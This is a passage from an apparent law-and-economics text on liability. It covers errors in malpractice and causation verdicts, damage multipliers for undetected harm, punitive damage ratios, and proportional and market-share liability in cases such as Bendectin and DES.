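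The reviewers' judgments are not an independent measure of the truth, because the reviewers could see how each claim had ended. This information could not be removed from the files, and it may have swayed them even though they were told to ignore it. That would make the legal process look more accurate than it was. The reviewers also judged error, which is not the same as legal negligence. However, the share of claims paid rose steadily with the reviewers' confidence that there had been an error, from 19 percent where there was little or no evidence of one to 84 percent where it was virtually certain, so many of the mistakes in payment were in close cases.

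The Harvard researchers had reached a much bleaker view. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched hospital records to malpractice claims. Reviewers thought negligence had injured 280 patients, of whom eight filed a claim. The researchers found 51 claims in all, most of which did not concern a negligent injury as the study defined it. *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critical commentary on the website of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, adds that the reviewers saw no evidence of any medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims.

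Half of the claims in the Harvard study lacked an injury, compared with 3 percent in the later study. The Harvard study had very few claims, and its doctors worked from hospital records and counted only injuries that lengthened a hospital stay or left a disability at discharge. The later reviewers had the insurers' whole files. The different definitions and records may explain much of the gap, which suggests that even whether a patient was injured can have more than one answer.

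Under strict liability for medical injuries, no one would have to decide whether the treatment involved an error, which would avoid most of the mistakes that Studdert and colleagues found in how claims were decided. But courts would still have to separate the effects of treatment from those of the illness that brought the patient to hospital, and doctors agree only moderately well when they make that judgment.

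### Mistaken causes

A court can trace a flooded mine to the reservoir above it, but it cannot trace a birth defect to a medicine from the defect alone, because some babies are born with defects whatever their mothers took. In the United States, many parents blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and sued its maker, Merrell Dow. Some juries awarded them damages, although studies comparing women who took the drug with those who didn't failed to show that it caused birth defects. Judges overturned a number of these verdicts. Merrell Dow still stopped selling the drug, and American regulators later approved a medicine with the same active ingredients.

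In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, one of the Bendectin cases, the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. That may prevent some mistakes, but it does so by making the judge another evaluator.

The litigation over silicone breast implants followed a similar course. Juries made large awards to women who believed that implants had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, and Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, sought bankruptcy protection. Later reviews of the research did not find that the implants caused those diseases. Nobody seriously disputed that implants can rupture, or that the tissue around them can harden painfully. A surgeon could check for these problems by looking, but only large comparisons of patients could settle whether implants caused the diseases.

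Strict liability would not have prevented either mistake, because both were about what caused the harm, not whether the defendant had been careful. It might have made such mistakes more common, because plaintiffs could have won without proving carelessness.

Mistakes of this kind have an unusual effect on incentives. Suppose that courts wrongly blame a firm for illnesses that occur whatever it does, at an expected cost of c for each unit it sells. Its expected cost per unit is then

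x + p(x)h + c.

Since c does not depend on x, the firm cannot reduce it by being careful, so it will take the same care as before and can only sell less. The mistaken verdicts work like a tax on the product, and if the product is a harmless medicine, much of the harm falls on patients who go without it. The firm will also have a strong reason to pay experts who dispute causation, whether or not its product is to blame.

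### Putting a price on harm

Once a court has found an injury and its cause, it has to turn the injury into a sum of money. Experiments on punitive damages suggest that people do this inconsistently. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, described personal injury cases to people eligible for jury service, who largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was and how severe the punishment should be, but varied much more in the dollar amounts they awarded. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, attribute the difference to the scales. Opinions were fairly uniform on a scale from 0 to 6 but unpredictable in dollars, which have no upper limit. Two jurors may both think a case deserves 5 out of 6, but one may take that to mean $200,000 and the other $10 million.

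Real juries can differ as widely. *Punitive Damages*, a book on this line of research, describes two identical cases against BMW, tried in the same Alabama court before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. Deliberation does not seem to reduce such differences. In a separate experiment with over 500 mock juries, Kahneman and colleagues found that it made large awards much larger and small ones smaller. *Punitive Damage Decision Making* compared judges with ordinary citizens and found that their punitive awards were similar in size and equally variable, although the judges' compensatory awards were less variable in some conditions.

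Basic strict liability involves no punitive damages, so these results apply to it only indirectly. Repair bills and lost wages give the court a figure to start from. But a juror who has to price pain, grief or the loss of a limb faces the same open-ended scale as one who has to price outrage, and will probably have the same trouble.

The experiments also count against the idea that conduct is always harder to judge than harm. The participants agreed quite well about the defendant's behaviour but disagreed about the money. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right, any more than it did at the Duluth trial, where most people also agreed with each other.

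Death presents a different difficulty, because two defensible ways of valuing it give very different answers. The first starts from what people pay for safety. If 100,000 people would each pay 100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay 10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and regulators use it to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. The second, generally used to set American damages for a death, starts from what the survivors have lost, especially the income the dead person would have provided. The injurer may therefore owe little for the death of a pensioner or a small child.

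The choice of measure affects prevention. Suppose the haulier could spend 150 on a trip to remove a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing someone. If a death costs 10 million, the precaution is worth 500 and the haulier should take it. But if the survivors would receive only 1 million, the precaution saves the haulier just 50 in expected damages. The haulier will then leave it out even if every court applies strict liability correctly, because the law sets damages to compensate the family, not to give the haulier the right incentive.

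### When errors in damages cancel out

Erratic awards may matter less for prevention than one would expect. Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, and Shavell showed that mistakes in damages need not weaken incentives if they are right on average and the injurer cannot foresee them. Suppose a court means to award the harm h but misses by an error e, which is sometimes positive and sometimes negative and averages zero. When the haulier decides how much care to take, it does not know what e will be, so its expected cost is

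x + p(x)(h + average of e) = x + p(x)h.

If a court's errors in measuring harm average out, expected damages are the same as if it made no mistakes. Suppose an accident does 100,000 of harm and courts award 50,000 or 150,000 with equal probability. A careful trip still brings expected damages of 200, and care still saves the haulier more than it costs. Courts could then save money by using tables of average values instead of investigating each victim's loss in detail.

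The result fails if courts consistently set damages too low or too high. Suppose they award only 40,000 for each accident. Care lowers the probability of an accident from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, so it now saves the haulier an average of 80 per trip in damages. Since care costs 100, the haulier stops taking it. If courts award 200,000 instead, the haulier will still take care, but each trip will cost it an average of 500 instead of 300, and it will give up trips that were worth making.

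It also fails if the haulier can tell in advance which way an error will go. Suppose the true harm from an accident is 100,000 on each of two routes, but courts award 40,000 on one, where most victims are retired, and 160,000 on the other, where most have high salaries. The average is right, but the haulier will be careless on the first route. Damages based on lost income tend to produce this kind of error, because anyone can see which neighbourhoods are poor.

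Even if errors in awards average out, they can still affect a firm that dislikes risk or cannot pay in full. A firm that dislikes risk may do less business because awards are unpredictable. A firm with only 100,000 to lose cannot fully pay an award of 150,000, so if awards of 50,000 and 150,000 are equally likely, it pays an average of 75,000, although the average award is 100,000.

Random mistakes about conduct do not cancel in the same way, because a firm can change the chance of a mistake by changing how it behaves. Suppose courts wrongly find a careful haulier negligent after a quarter of its accidents. Its expected liability per trip is then 50, a quarter of 200. It would pay 30 for a conspicuous precaution that removed all doubt about its care, even if the precaution prevented only 10 of expected harm. Strict liability has an advantage here, because the mistakes that remain under it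 may cancel out. This advantage does not extend to the Bendectin verdicts, which all raised the maker's costs with nothing to offset them.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

Whether water entered Fletcher's mine was a question of fact, but treating the flooding as a harm for which a neighbour must pay was a decision, and so was setting the sum. This distinction is easy to miss with floods and broken bones because hardly anyone disputes that they are harms. It is obvious when a baker loses half his customers to a better baker across the street. He may suffer a greater loss than someone whose cellar floods, but he has no legal claim against his competitor.

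Researchers also have to decide what counts as harm. In nine of the claims that Studdert and colleagues reviewed, the patient had no physical injury and complained only that a doctor had not obtained informed consent. The researchers classed these claims separately, as "dignitary injury", and left them out of the comparison between merit and payment. Five of the nine led to payment. Better evidence about what happened would not settle whether those five payments were correct, because that depends on whether being treated without proper consent is a harm in itself.

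It is largely true that physical injuries, unlike good conduct, are facts that persuasion cannot change, and the studies of malpractice give this modest support. But strict liability does not base sanctions on facts alone, because people choose which injuries count and what they are worth before the facts can trigger any payment.

Choosing which injuries count still differs from judging conduct, because legislatures and courts usually make that choice in general terms before the accident. A particular defendant therefore has little chance to influence it by being charming or evasive at trial. The choice may be a bad one, and an industry may lobby for a narrow definition of harm, but such lobbying is harder than misleading a single inspector.

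Cause is well anchored when the injury follows quickly and has few other explanations, as with a flood or a severed finger, and a court will then probably judge cause more accurately than care. With diseases that have many possible causes, it may judge cause no more accurately, and it can make errors in the same direction for years. Value is well anchored only where there is an invoice or a market price. For pain, grief and death, a court's figure is at least as much a matter of opinion as its view of the defendant's behaviour. Random errors in these figures are tolerable mainly because firms cannot predict them. A firm under strict liability gains nothing by persuading a court that it was careful, so it will argue instead that something else caused the injury, or that the injury was worth less than the victim says.

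## Can larger penalties make up for undetected harm?

Many injurers never have to pay. A cyclist knocked into a ditch at night may not see the lorry's number plate, and someone with a small loss may decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. One remedy is to raise the penalty for those who do pay. Economists have a simple rule for how much to raise it, but applying the rule requires an estimate of how many harms go unpunished, and firms may respond to the higher penalty by hiding harm better.

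### Deriving the rule

Suppose victims trace only one in four of the haulier's accidents back to it. A careless trip still does 400 in expected harm, but the haulier now expects to pay only 100 in damages. A careful trip costs it 150, made up of 100 for precautions and 50 in expected damages, so it drops the precautions. It also makes every trip that is worth more than 100 to it, although each does 400 in expected harm.

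If courts multiply damages by four, the haulier pays 400,000 for an accident that does 100,000 of harm whenever a victim traces it to the firm. On average, a careless trip then costs the haulier 400 and a careful one 300, just as if every victim had sued and won. Choosing the better driver, who costs 30 and prevents 80 of harm, is also worthwhile again. Without the multiplier, that choice would save the haulier only 20 in damages.

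More generally, let d be the probability that an injurer has to pay for a harm h, and let F be the penalty. The expected sanction for each harm is dF, which equals h when

F = h/d.

Each trip then costs the haulier x + p(x)d(h/d) = x + p(x)h, which is the full cost to society. The factor 1/d is the detection multiplier. Economists usually write the rule as h/p, but in the accident model p already stands for the probability of an accident.

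In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) give the example of a $1,000 harm that the authorities detect a quarter of the time, and say the fine should be $4,000. They trace this way of setting fines to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit a 1968 article by Gary Becker with reviving the subject. Becker also treated the chance of detection as something the state can choose. If the state raises the fine from $4,000 to $10,000, it can let detection fall to 10 percent and save on enforcement, while the expected fine stays at $1,000. By this reasoning, the state should set the highest possible fine and employ very few inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell accept this conclusion for people who are indifferent to risk, but think that in practice fines should usually be lower.

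The multiplier has to be more accurate under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose a precaution costing $700 would prevent the $1,000 harm. If courts apply a negligence rule without error, any fine above $2,800 makes people take the precaution, and even a $40,000 fine does no damage because careful people never pay it. A strictly liable firm can be fined however careful it is, so a multiplier of eight instead of four would make the haulier give up worthwhile trips, just as awards of twice the harm would if every victim sued.

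### Estimating what nobody reported

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, thinks courts can often roughly estimate the chance that an injurer will have to pay, and that mistakes may not matter if the penalties are right on average. But if a court's guesses vary, the penalties will be too high on average even when the guesses are right on average. If the true chance is 2 percent, the multiplier should be 50. A court that guesses 1 percent half the time and 3 percent the other half will use multipliers of 100 and 33, which average about 67. These errors are worst for rarely detected harms, which most need a multiplier and leave the fewest records for estimating the chance.

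Courts see only the cases that come to light. Craswell points out that if a court asks how likely a defendant was to pay, given that it left enough evidence for the victim to win, the answer is 100 percent and there would be no multiplier. The court has to estimate the odds that the firm would have to pay as they stood when it chose its precautions. The students who judged the Duluth drawbridge had trouble with the same sort of estimate.

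To set a penalty multiplier for undetected harm, an evaluator must again make a judgment, this time about how visible the harm was rather than how careful the firm was. The firm has a reason to argue that its victims nearly always find out, because a higher detection rate means a smaller multiplier.

### When careful firms are harder to catch

The derivation also assumes that d stays the same however the firm behaves. Craswell shows what happens if it does not, using a firm with a 1 percent chance of leaking toxic waste. A leak would do $6 million of damage, but the firm could reduce that to $5 million by changing its operations. The change reduces expected harm by $10,000. If the firm has to pay after a quarter of leaks either way, the change reduces its expected liability by only $2,500, and a multiplier of four corrects this.

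Now suppose investigators concentrate on large leaks, so the firm pays only 10 percent of the time if it makes the change. Making the change then reduces its expected liability from $15,000 to $5,000 without any multiplier. This $10,000 saving already gives the firm the right incentive.

| Chance of having to pay, before and after the change | Multipliers set case by case | Single multiplier that gives the right incentive |
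|---|---|---|
| 25%, then 25% | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| 25%, then 20% | 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 25%, then 10% | 4 and 10 | 1 |
| 25%, then 5% | 4 and 20 | 0.8 |

Setting the multiplier case by case gives the right incentive in every row, but the resulting penalties can look odd. In the third row, a firm that made the change pays $50 million after a leak, while one that did not pays $24 million. A compromise multiplier of five for everyone would make the incentive much too strong, because the firm's expected liability would fall by $50,000 for a change worth $10,000.

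Craswell concludes that the multiplier is seldom the only way to achieve the right deterrence. A legislature could set a single multiplier, such as the triple damages in American antitrust law, or a flat fine, as for failing to stop at a stop sign. It could also cap damages or change the legal standard. These alternatives often need smaller penalties. But choosing the right single multiplier requires estimating how the odds of punishment would have changed if the firm had behaved slightly better, which is harder to know than the odds themselves.

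His objection is strongest against multipliers in negligence cases, where a careful firm has a better chance of winning. Under strict liability, the court does not judge care, so the odds of winning should vary less. The case-by-case multiplier also has an advantage under strict liability because it corrects the activity level. In the third row, a firm that makes the change and faces no multiplier expects to pay $5,000 for an activity that does expected harm of $50,000. The firm has the right incentive to make the change but far too little incentive to do less of the activity.

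### Paying to stay hidden

Offenders can also reduce the chance of detection without reducing the harm. Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) shows that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one if offenders can spend money to avoid it.

Suppose the haulier can pay 70 a trip to use unmarked lorries, which cuts the chance that a victim traces an accident from 25 to 10 percent. The haulier's expected cost per trip, including precautions and any unmarked lorries, depends on the multiplier as follows.

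| What the haulier does | No multiplier | Multiplier of four | Multiplier of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, marked lorries | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Careful, marked lorries | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| Careless, unmarked lorries | 110 | 230 | 470 |
| Careful, unmarked lorries | 190 | 250 | 370 |

Without a multiplier, the haulier is careless but does not hide. With a multiplier of four, which is meant to make it careful, its cheapest choice is to hide and stay careless. Each trip then costs society 470, including the money spent on hiding, compared with 400 without a multiplier. A multiplier of ten, which matches the new odds of detection, makes the haulier careful, but it still wastes 70 on hiding. At that multiplier, a careful haulier with marked lorries would pay 600 for trips that cost society 300.

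Courts could apply the multiplier of ten only to hauliers that hide and keep four for the rest, so that hiding would save no money. But courts would then have to find out what each haulier had done to avoid detection, which would mean judging conduct again.

Avoidance leads to losses for individuals as well as firms. Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, argues that individuals who evade the law also give up opportunities for productive work. These losses are hard to observe, but he thinks they may be large in total.

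### Limits on the size of penalties

If the chance of detection is low enough, the penalty needed to make up for undetected harm exceeds the injurer's assets, and raising a penalty above what the injurer can pay has no further effect. Other limits apply even to firms that can pay.

Raising penalties enough to fully offset the chance of escaping detection may deter risk-averse people too much, and it also makes them bear more risk. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, notes that a 20 percent chance of losing $1,000 deters a risk-averse person more than a 40 percent chance of losing $500, although the average loss is $200 in both cases. Risk aversion matters less for insured firms and for large companies whose shareholders hold many other investments.

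Those companies' customers may still dislike the risk. Craswell considers product defects that cause $5 million of harm, for which customers win damages a quarter of the time. Without a multiplier, the firm's prices have to cover $1.25 million of liability. With a multiplier of four, they have to cover $5 million, and only the customers who sue successfully get the extra money back. He compares this to making every buyer of the product pay for a lottery ticket.

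Penalties also need to rise with the harm. If the law punishes kidnapping as severely as it can, a kidnapper faces no further penalty for killing the victim. The multiplier does not cause this problem by itself, because the penalty, h/d, rises with h. If each gallon of dumped waste does $100 of harm, a polluter's expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five. But once the penalty reaches its upper limit, doing more harm does not increase it.

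Multiplying damages also multiplies the cost of courts' mistakes. If courts wrongly blame a harmless medicine, as they did with Bendectin, at an expected cost of c per unit, a multiplier of four raises that cost to 4c.

When fines reach their limit, the state can turn to prison, but longer sentences may be a poor substitute for catching more offenders. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the first years in prison may be the worst, and that people give less weight to years far in the future. If so, doubling a sentence less than doubles its deterrent effect. Offenders may also know only roughly what range of sentences is possible. A robber who knows that sentences run from one month to ten years may not notice a rise in the average, but may notice that the police are arresting more people. These arguments suggest that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, but they don't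 establish how much more.

### Finding more harms and rewarding reports

The most direct way to address these difficulties is to increase d. If a firm should pay $20 million when d is 25 percent but can pay only $10 million, the state can restore the incentive by raising d to 50 percent. Investigators cost money, so states usually stop short of that. The expense is easier to justify when one patrol detects many kinds of offence. For example, police patrolling a road can catch both litterers and dangerous drivers. Cutting patrols and raising the fine for littering would therefore weaken the deterrence of dangerous driving, for which penalties may already be at their maximum.

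Another reply is to reduce the fine for injurers who report themselves. If the fine for a violation is $1,000 and the authorities catch 10 percent of violators, someone who stays silent faces an expected fine of $100. Polinsky and Shavell show that reducing the fine to $95 or $99 for self-reporters will persuade violators to report, with almost no loss of deterrence. The authorities save the cost of finding these violators, who pay a small, certain fine instead of risking a $1,000 one.

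Strict liability makes it especially easy to set a penalty that encourages firms to report accidents. If the haulier stays silent after an accident, it has a one-in-four chance of paying 400,000, or 100,000 on average. It will therefore report the accident if the penalty for doing so is slightly below 100,000, the amount of harm caused. Firms that report pay ordinary compensation, and the multiplier applies only to those that stay silent.

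This also makes errors in the multiplier less serious. If courts set the penalty for silence too high, a haulier that knows about its accidents can report them and pay no more than the harm. Even a multiplier of ten does not discourage useful trips, because a careful haulier that reports pays about 300 a trip, while hiding its lorries and staying silent would cost it 370.

The scheme works only if the firm knows it has done harm. The owner of a leaking underground tank may not know there is anything to report until somebody else finds the leak. A court could excuse an owner who did not report a leak out of ignorance, but it would then have to judge what the owner knew.

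### What American courts allow

Courts in the United States can apply a multiplier by awarding punitive damages. Since the defendant also pays compensation, a multiplier of four means punitive damages of three times the harm. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Polinsky and Shavell argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) agrees that the award should make up for the times the defendant escaped liability in the past. He would allow it even when the defendant's behaviour was not egregious, and warns that enormous awards based only on moral offence can deter too much.

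Craswell names several judges, including Stephen Breyer and Richard Posner, who have recognised the multiplier, which raises damages to make up for undetected harm, as a possible rationale for punitive damages. But the law gives great weight to how reprehensible the conduct was, and the leading cases concern the ratio of punitive damages to harm.

The harm in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* was easy to miss. Ira Gore drove his new BMW for about nine months without noticing a flaw, until a detailer he had hired found signs that it had been repainted, which BMW had not disclosed (Stevens, 1996). Gore's punitive award of $2 million was 500 times his loss. The U.S. Supreme Court (1996) said that it could not draw a mathematical line between acceptable and unacceptable ratios, but that this one was clearly too high. In *State Farm*, in 2003, it rejected a ratio of 145 to 1 and indicated that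 ratios should generally be in single digits.

Later that year, Posner's (2003) opinion for a federal appeals court in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc* upheld a much larger ratio. A Motel 6 in downtown Chicago had given Burl and Desiree Mathias a room that it knew was infested with bedbugs. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2003), the court approved $186,000 in punitive damages against $5,000 in compensation per guest, and held that a large ratio may be necessary when conduct is outrageous but the harm is slight. A blog post, *Seventh Circuit Affirms Large Punitive Award After State Farm* (2003), explains that the court treated the Supreme Court's language about single-digit ratios as discretionary.

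The h/d rule implies a chance of having to pay at which each award would have been the right size.

| Case | Harm | Punitive damages | Ratio | Outcome | Chance of paying that would justify the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gore* | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 | Too high | 1 in 501 |
| *State Farm* | $1 million | $145 million | 145 | Too high | 1 in 146 |
| *Mathias*, each guest | $5,000 | $186,000 | 37 | Upheld | About 1 in 38 |

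If punitive damages are limited to nine times compensatory damages, an injurer pays at most ten times the harm, which fully offsets missed harms only if injurers pay for at least one in ten. That limit may be too low for hidden defects. If one buyer in 50 discovered the new paint and sued successfully, BMW should have paid $200,000 for Gore's $4,000 loss, and the punitive part would have been 49 times the harm. Bedbugs are easier to notice, but few guests may think a few thousand dollars is worth a lawsuit, so the motel could also expect to escape most claims.

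Even without a legal limit, jurors might not apply the rule. Craswell notes that they, and sometimes judges, are reluctant to impose penalties that seem too large. A jury that has to charge the better-behaved polluter $50 million because it was hard to catch may prefer to find it not liable, which would further reduce the chance of payment.

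## Who should pay when the cause of a harm is uncertain?

A detection multiplier raises penalties to allow for harms that nobody traces. But sometimes the victim has sued a suspect and cannot show that it caused the harm. A man with leukaemia who lives beside a chemical plant may know exactly what the plant released but not whether he would have fallen ill without those releases.

### Causes and probabilities

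Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, contrasts this backward-looking test with a forward-looking one, under which an act is a cause if it made the harm more likely. In an 1899 American case, a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. The speeding was a but-for cause, because a slower streetcar would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. But speeding did not make such an accident more likely, and the court did not assign liability for the coincidence.

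The usual difficulty with diseases is that researchers may be confident that an exposure raises the risk but unable to say whose illness it caused.

In American civil courts, the plaintiff must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50 percent. Suppose 100 people in a region would get a certain cancer each year anyway, and emissions from a plant add more cases that look exactly the same. Everyone who falls ill sues, and the plant is strictly liable.

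| Cases a year | Cases the plant caused | Probability that it caused any one case | Cases it pays for under the 50 percent threshold | Cases it pays for under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 40 | 29% | 0 | 40 |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 220 | 120 | 55% | 220 | 120 |

If there are b background cases and the plant adds e more, the probability that it caused any given patient's disease is e/(b + e). This exceeds one half only when e is larger than b, so the plant pays nothing until it has more than doubled the number of cases, and then it pays for all of them. Under a stricter standard of proof, the plant can cause more cases before it has to pay. Some writers equate the standard in Spanish courts with a probability of at least 80 percent, which would let the plant add almost 400 cases to the original 100 without paying anything.

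Suppose each case does harm of 100,000. At 140 cases, a filter that costs 1 million and prevents 30 cases would save society a net 2 million, but the plant owes nothing with or without it and so will not buy it. At 220 cases, the plant owes 22 million. If it prevents just 20 cases, it owes nothing, so it would pay up to 22 million to avoid 2 million of harm. It would then have no reason to prevent any of the 100 cases it still causes. Ben-Shahar reports that writers call repeated escapes from liability "recurring misses". A firm with 40 percent of the market for a harmful product may not be the probable culprit in any case, however many people the product injures.

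### Paying for a share of the harm

Under proportional liability, the injurer pays each victim's loss multiplied by the probability that it caused that loss. The plant's total bill is (b + e) × e/(b + e), which equals e, the number of cases it caused. The filter now saves the plant 3 million, so it is worth buying. *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (Rosenberg, 1984) proposed such a rule for makers of toxic substances. *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1985) used a model of incentives to show how a threshold can distort behaviour.

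Under this rule the plant pays the right total, but every patient receives the wrong amount. With 140 cases, each patient receives about 28,600. The 40 people whom the plant made ill get less than a third of what they lost, and the other 100 get the same sum for an illness the plant did not cause.

David Kaye defended the 50 percent threshold on this ground in 1982. Ben-Shahar illustrates his argument with a harm of $100 that the defendant caused with a probability of 40 percent. If the court awards nothing, its expected error is $40. If it awards $40, it has a 40 percent chance of awarding $60 too little and a 60 percent chance of awarding $40 too much, for an expected error of $48. In the plant example, the errors total 4 million under the threshold and about 5.7 million under proportional liability. But Kaye counts errors only after people have fallen ill. Under the threshold, the plant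 never buys the filter, and 30 people a year get a cancer that the filter could have prevented. His argument carries much more weight if the aim is to compensate the right people than if it is to prevent harm.

Proportional liability also makes litigation more expensive. People with weak claims can sue, plaintiffs can sue more defendants, and the court has to settle on an exact probability rather than just decide whether it exceeds 50 percent. The 50 percent threshold also gives plaintiffs a reason to look for better evidence, since they get nothing if they fall short of it. To reduce the cost of litigation, Rosenberg proposed trying mass exposure cases as class actions and paying claimants according to a schedule. A court that hears all 140 patients' claims together needs one estimate of the background rate rather than 140 opinions about individual tumours.

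The result then depends heavily on that one estimate. Suppose the plant's experts persuade the court that the background is 115 cases a year when it is really 100. With 220 cases in all, the probability that the plant caused a given case falls from 55 to 48 percent. Under the threshold rule, the plant's bill drops from 22 million to nothing, but under proportional liability it drops only from 12 million to 10.5 million. Proportional liability is therefore much less sensitive to small errors, so a firm has less to gain from causing them.

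Chance variation can distort a charge based on cases above the background rate. If cases arise independently, a background of 100 cases a year will typically vary by about ten. A court that charged a harmless plant for every case above 100, and refunded nothing in years below 100, would make it pay for about four cases a year on average. That would tax something that had hurt nobody, as the Bendectin litigation did. Using several years of data would reduce the error, as would comparing the region with similar ones that have no plant.

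### One drug, hundreds of makers

Sometimes a victim knows which product caused the harm but not which company made it. Doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages until American regulators banned that use in 1971, after studies had shown that it harmed the children of women who took it. Some of their daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer at least ten years after exposure. The drug was not patented, and about 300 companies made it to the same formula, according to the New York Court of Appeals in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). Pharmacists filled prescriptions from whatever they had in stock. By the time a daughter fell ill, usually nobody could identify the company that had made her mother's pills.

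Judith Sindell sued eleven drug companies in California after having a malignant bladder tumour removed. The trial judge dismissed her claims because she could not identify who had made the drug. Her best precedent was *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case in which two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and one of them, nobody knew which, hit him in the eye. The chance that either hunter had done it was exactly 50 percent, so neither would have been liable under the usual threshold of more than 50 percent. But the court held each liable for the whole loss unless he could prove that the shot was not his.

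In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court of California declined to extend that rule to five defendants out of about 200 possible ones, since the company responsible might well be absent. It reasoned instead that if the companies in court had sold 90 percent of the DES used to prevent miscarriages, there was only a 10 percent chance that the company responsible was missing. A plaintiff who sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the drug could therefore recover from each in proportion to its share. A company could avoid liability by proving that it could not have made the pills, and one had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

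Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company would now pay even when it had very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. He was right about any single plaintiff, but the majority defended the rule by its effect across all the judgments together. A company that sold a tenth of the DES and pays a tenth of every judgment ends up paying for roughly the harm its own pills did. That holds only if every maker's product is equally dangerous. This was plausible for DES because the formula was identical, but it would not be true of cars, for example.

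Market-share liability also weakens firms' incentive to make their products safer. If ten firms have equal sales and each firm's product does 1 million of harm a year, each firm pays a tenth of the 10 million total. One firm could make its product harmless for 400,000, but this would reduce total harm to 9 million and its own bill to 900,000. It would save only 100,000, so it will not make the change. The other nine firms would get most of the benefit. If the firm stopped selling, it would save the full million. The rule therefore charges a firm the right amount for how much it sells, but the firm saves only a tenth of the harm it prevents by making its product safer, unless the court adjusts its share to reflect the improvement.

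Wisconsin's highest court tried something closer to that adjustment in 1984, making each company liable for the risk it had created for the particular plaintiff. The New York judges thought this too open-ended for the nearly 500 DES cases pending in their state. They had also seen parties in California spend years arguing about local market shares before falling back on national ones, so they adopted national shares from the start. According to LexPlug's *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co*, the court also barred a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy from escaping liability by proving that it had not made the pills the plaintiff's mother took. The Pink Sheet, a trade publication, quotes the court conceding that national shares would probably not match the injuries each company had caused in New York. Such a payment is closer to a tax on having sold DES than to damages for hurting somebody.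 The highest courts of Missouri and Iowa refused to create any remedy for women who could not name the maker.

In 1988 the Supreme Court of California held that the maker of a properly prepared prescription drug is liable only for failing to warn of dangers that it knew about or that science could have revealed at the time. Someone therefore has to judge what the company ought to have known, even if nobody disputes the harm or the market shares.

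### Joint and several liability

The same 1988 decision settled who bears the share of a maker that is bankrupt or absent. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole judgment from any one of the liable parties, as the man shot in the eye could from either hunter. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Suppose a court awards 1 million against three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the firm with the largest share is bankrupt. The victim gets 500,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the two solvent firms owe the full million, and the victim can collect all of it from the firm with the 20 percent share.

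California chose several liability for DES because market shares were meant to keep each maker's bill close to the harm its own pills had done. Several liability is also better for prevention among firms that can pay, because raising a firm's bill to cover a bankrupt rival's share gives it no useful information about its own product. But victims bear the loss when a maker cannot pay its share.

Each cause's share of the harm is harder to define when the causes combine. Ben-Shahar describes two fires that threatened a field. Alone, the first had a 10 percent chance of destroying it and the second had a 20 percent chance, but together they had a 50 percent chance. If the crop is worth 100,000, the expected loss is 50,000. Without the first fire it would have been 20,000, so that fire adds 30,000. Without the second it would have been 10,000, so that fire adds 40,000. Together these contributions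 total 70,000, which is more than the expected loss.

The court could make the shares add up by averaging each fire's effect when it comes first and when it comes second, which gives 20,000 and 30,000. But a farmer who gained 25,000 from lighting the first fire would then go ahead, although it adds 30,000 to the expected loss. Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed in 1991 that each party should pay the full amount it adds, with any excess over the victim's loss going to the state. This gives the parties the right incentives, as does Shavell's proposal to have damages paid to the state, but together they pay more than the harm.

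### Charging for pollution that nobody can trace

Segerson had already used similar reasoning in 1988 for pollution from many sources, such as fertiliser that rain washes off farms into a lake. Inspectors can measure the total pollution in the lake but not each farm's contribution, so her scheme makes each farm's charge depend on the total.

Suppose three farms drain into a lake, and each tonne of fertiliser that reaches it causes damage of 100. If the farms split the damage equally, a farm that keeps one tonne out of the lake saves only 33, the same weakness as in market-share liability. The state can instead charge each farm 100 for every tonne in the lake above a target, so that the farm saves the full 100 of damage it prevents. Together the three farms would then pay 300 for each tonne above the target, three times the damage. To offset this, the state can set the target at the level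 it expects when every farm takes proper care, and pay the farms when the lake is cleaner than that.

Under the scheme, no one has to decide which farm polluted the lake, which is the judgment that most often fails, but other difficulties arise. A careful farmer still pays when heavy rain or careless neighbours add to the pollution, and with hundreds of farms the bill could ruin him. The farmers might also act together. Each tonne they keep out of the lake saves them 300 in total, so they would spend up to 300 to prevent damage of 100. Finally, a farmer cannot work out from the charge what to change unless he knows how his own fertiliser affects the lake.

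### Climate damage

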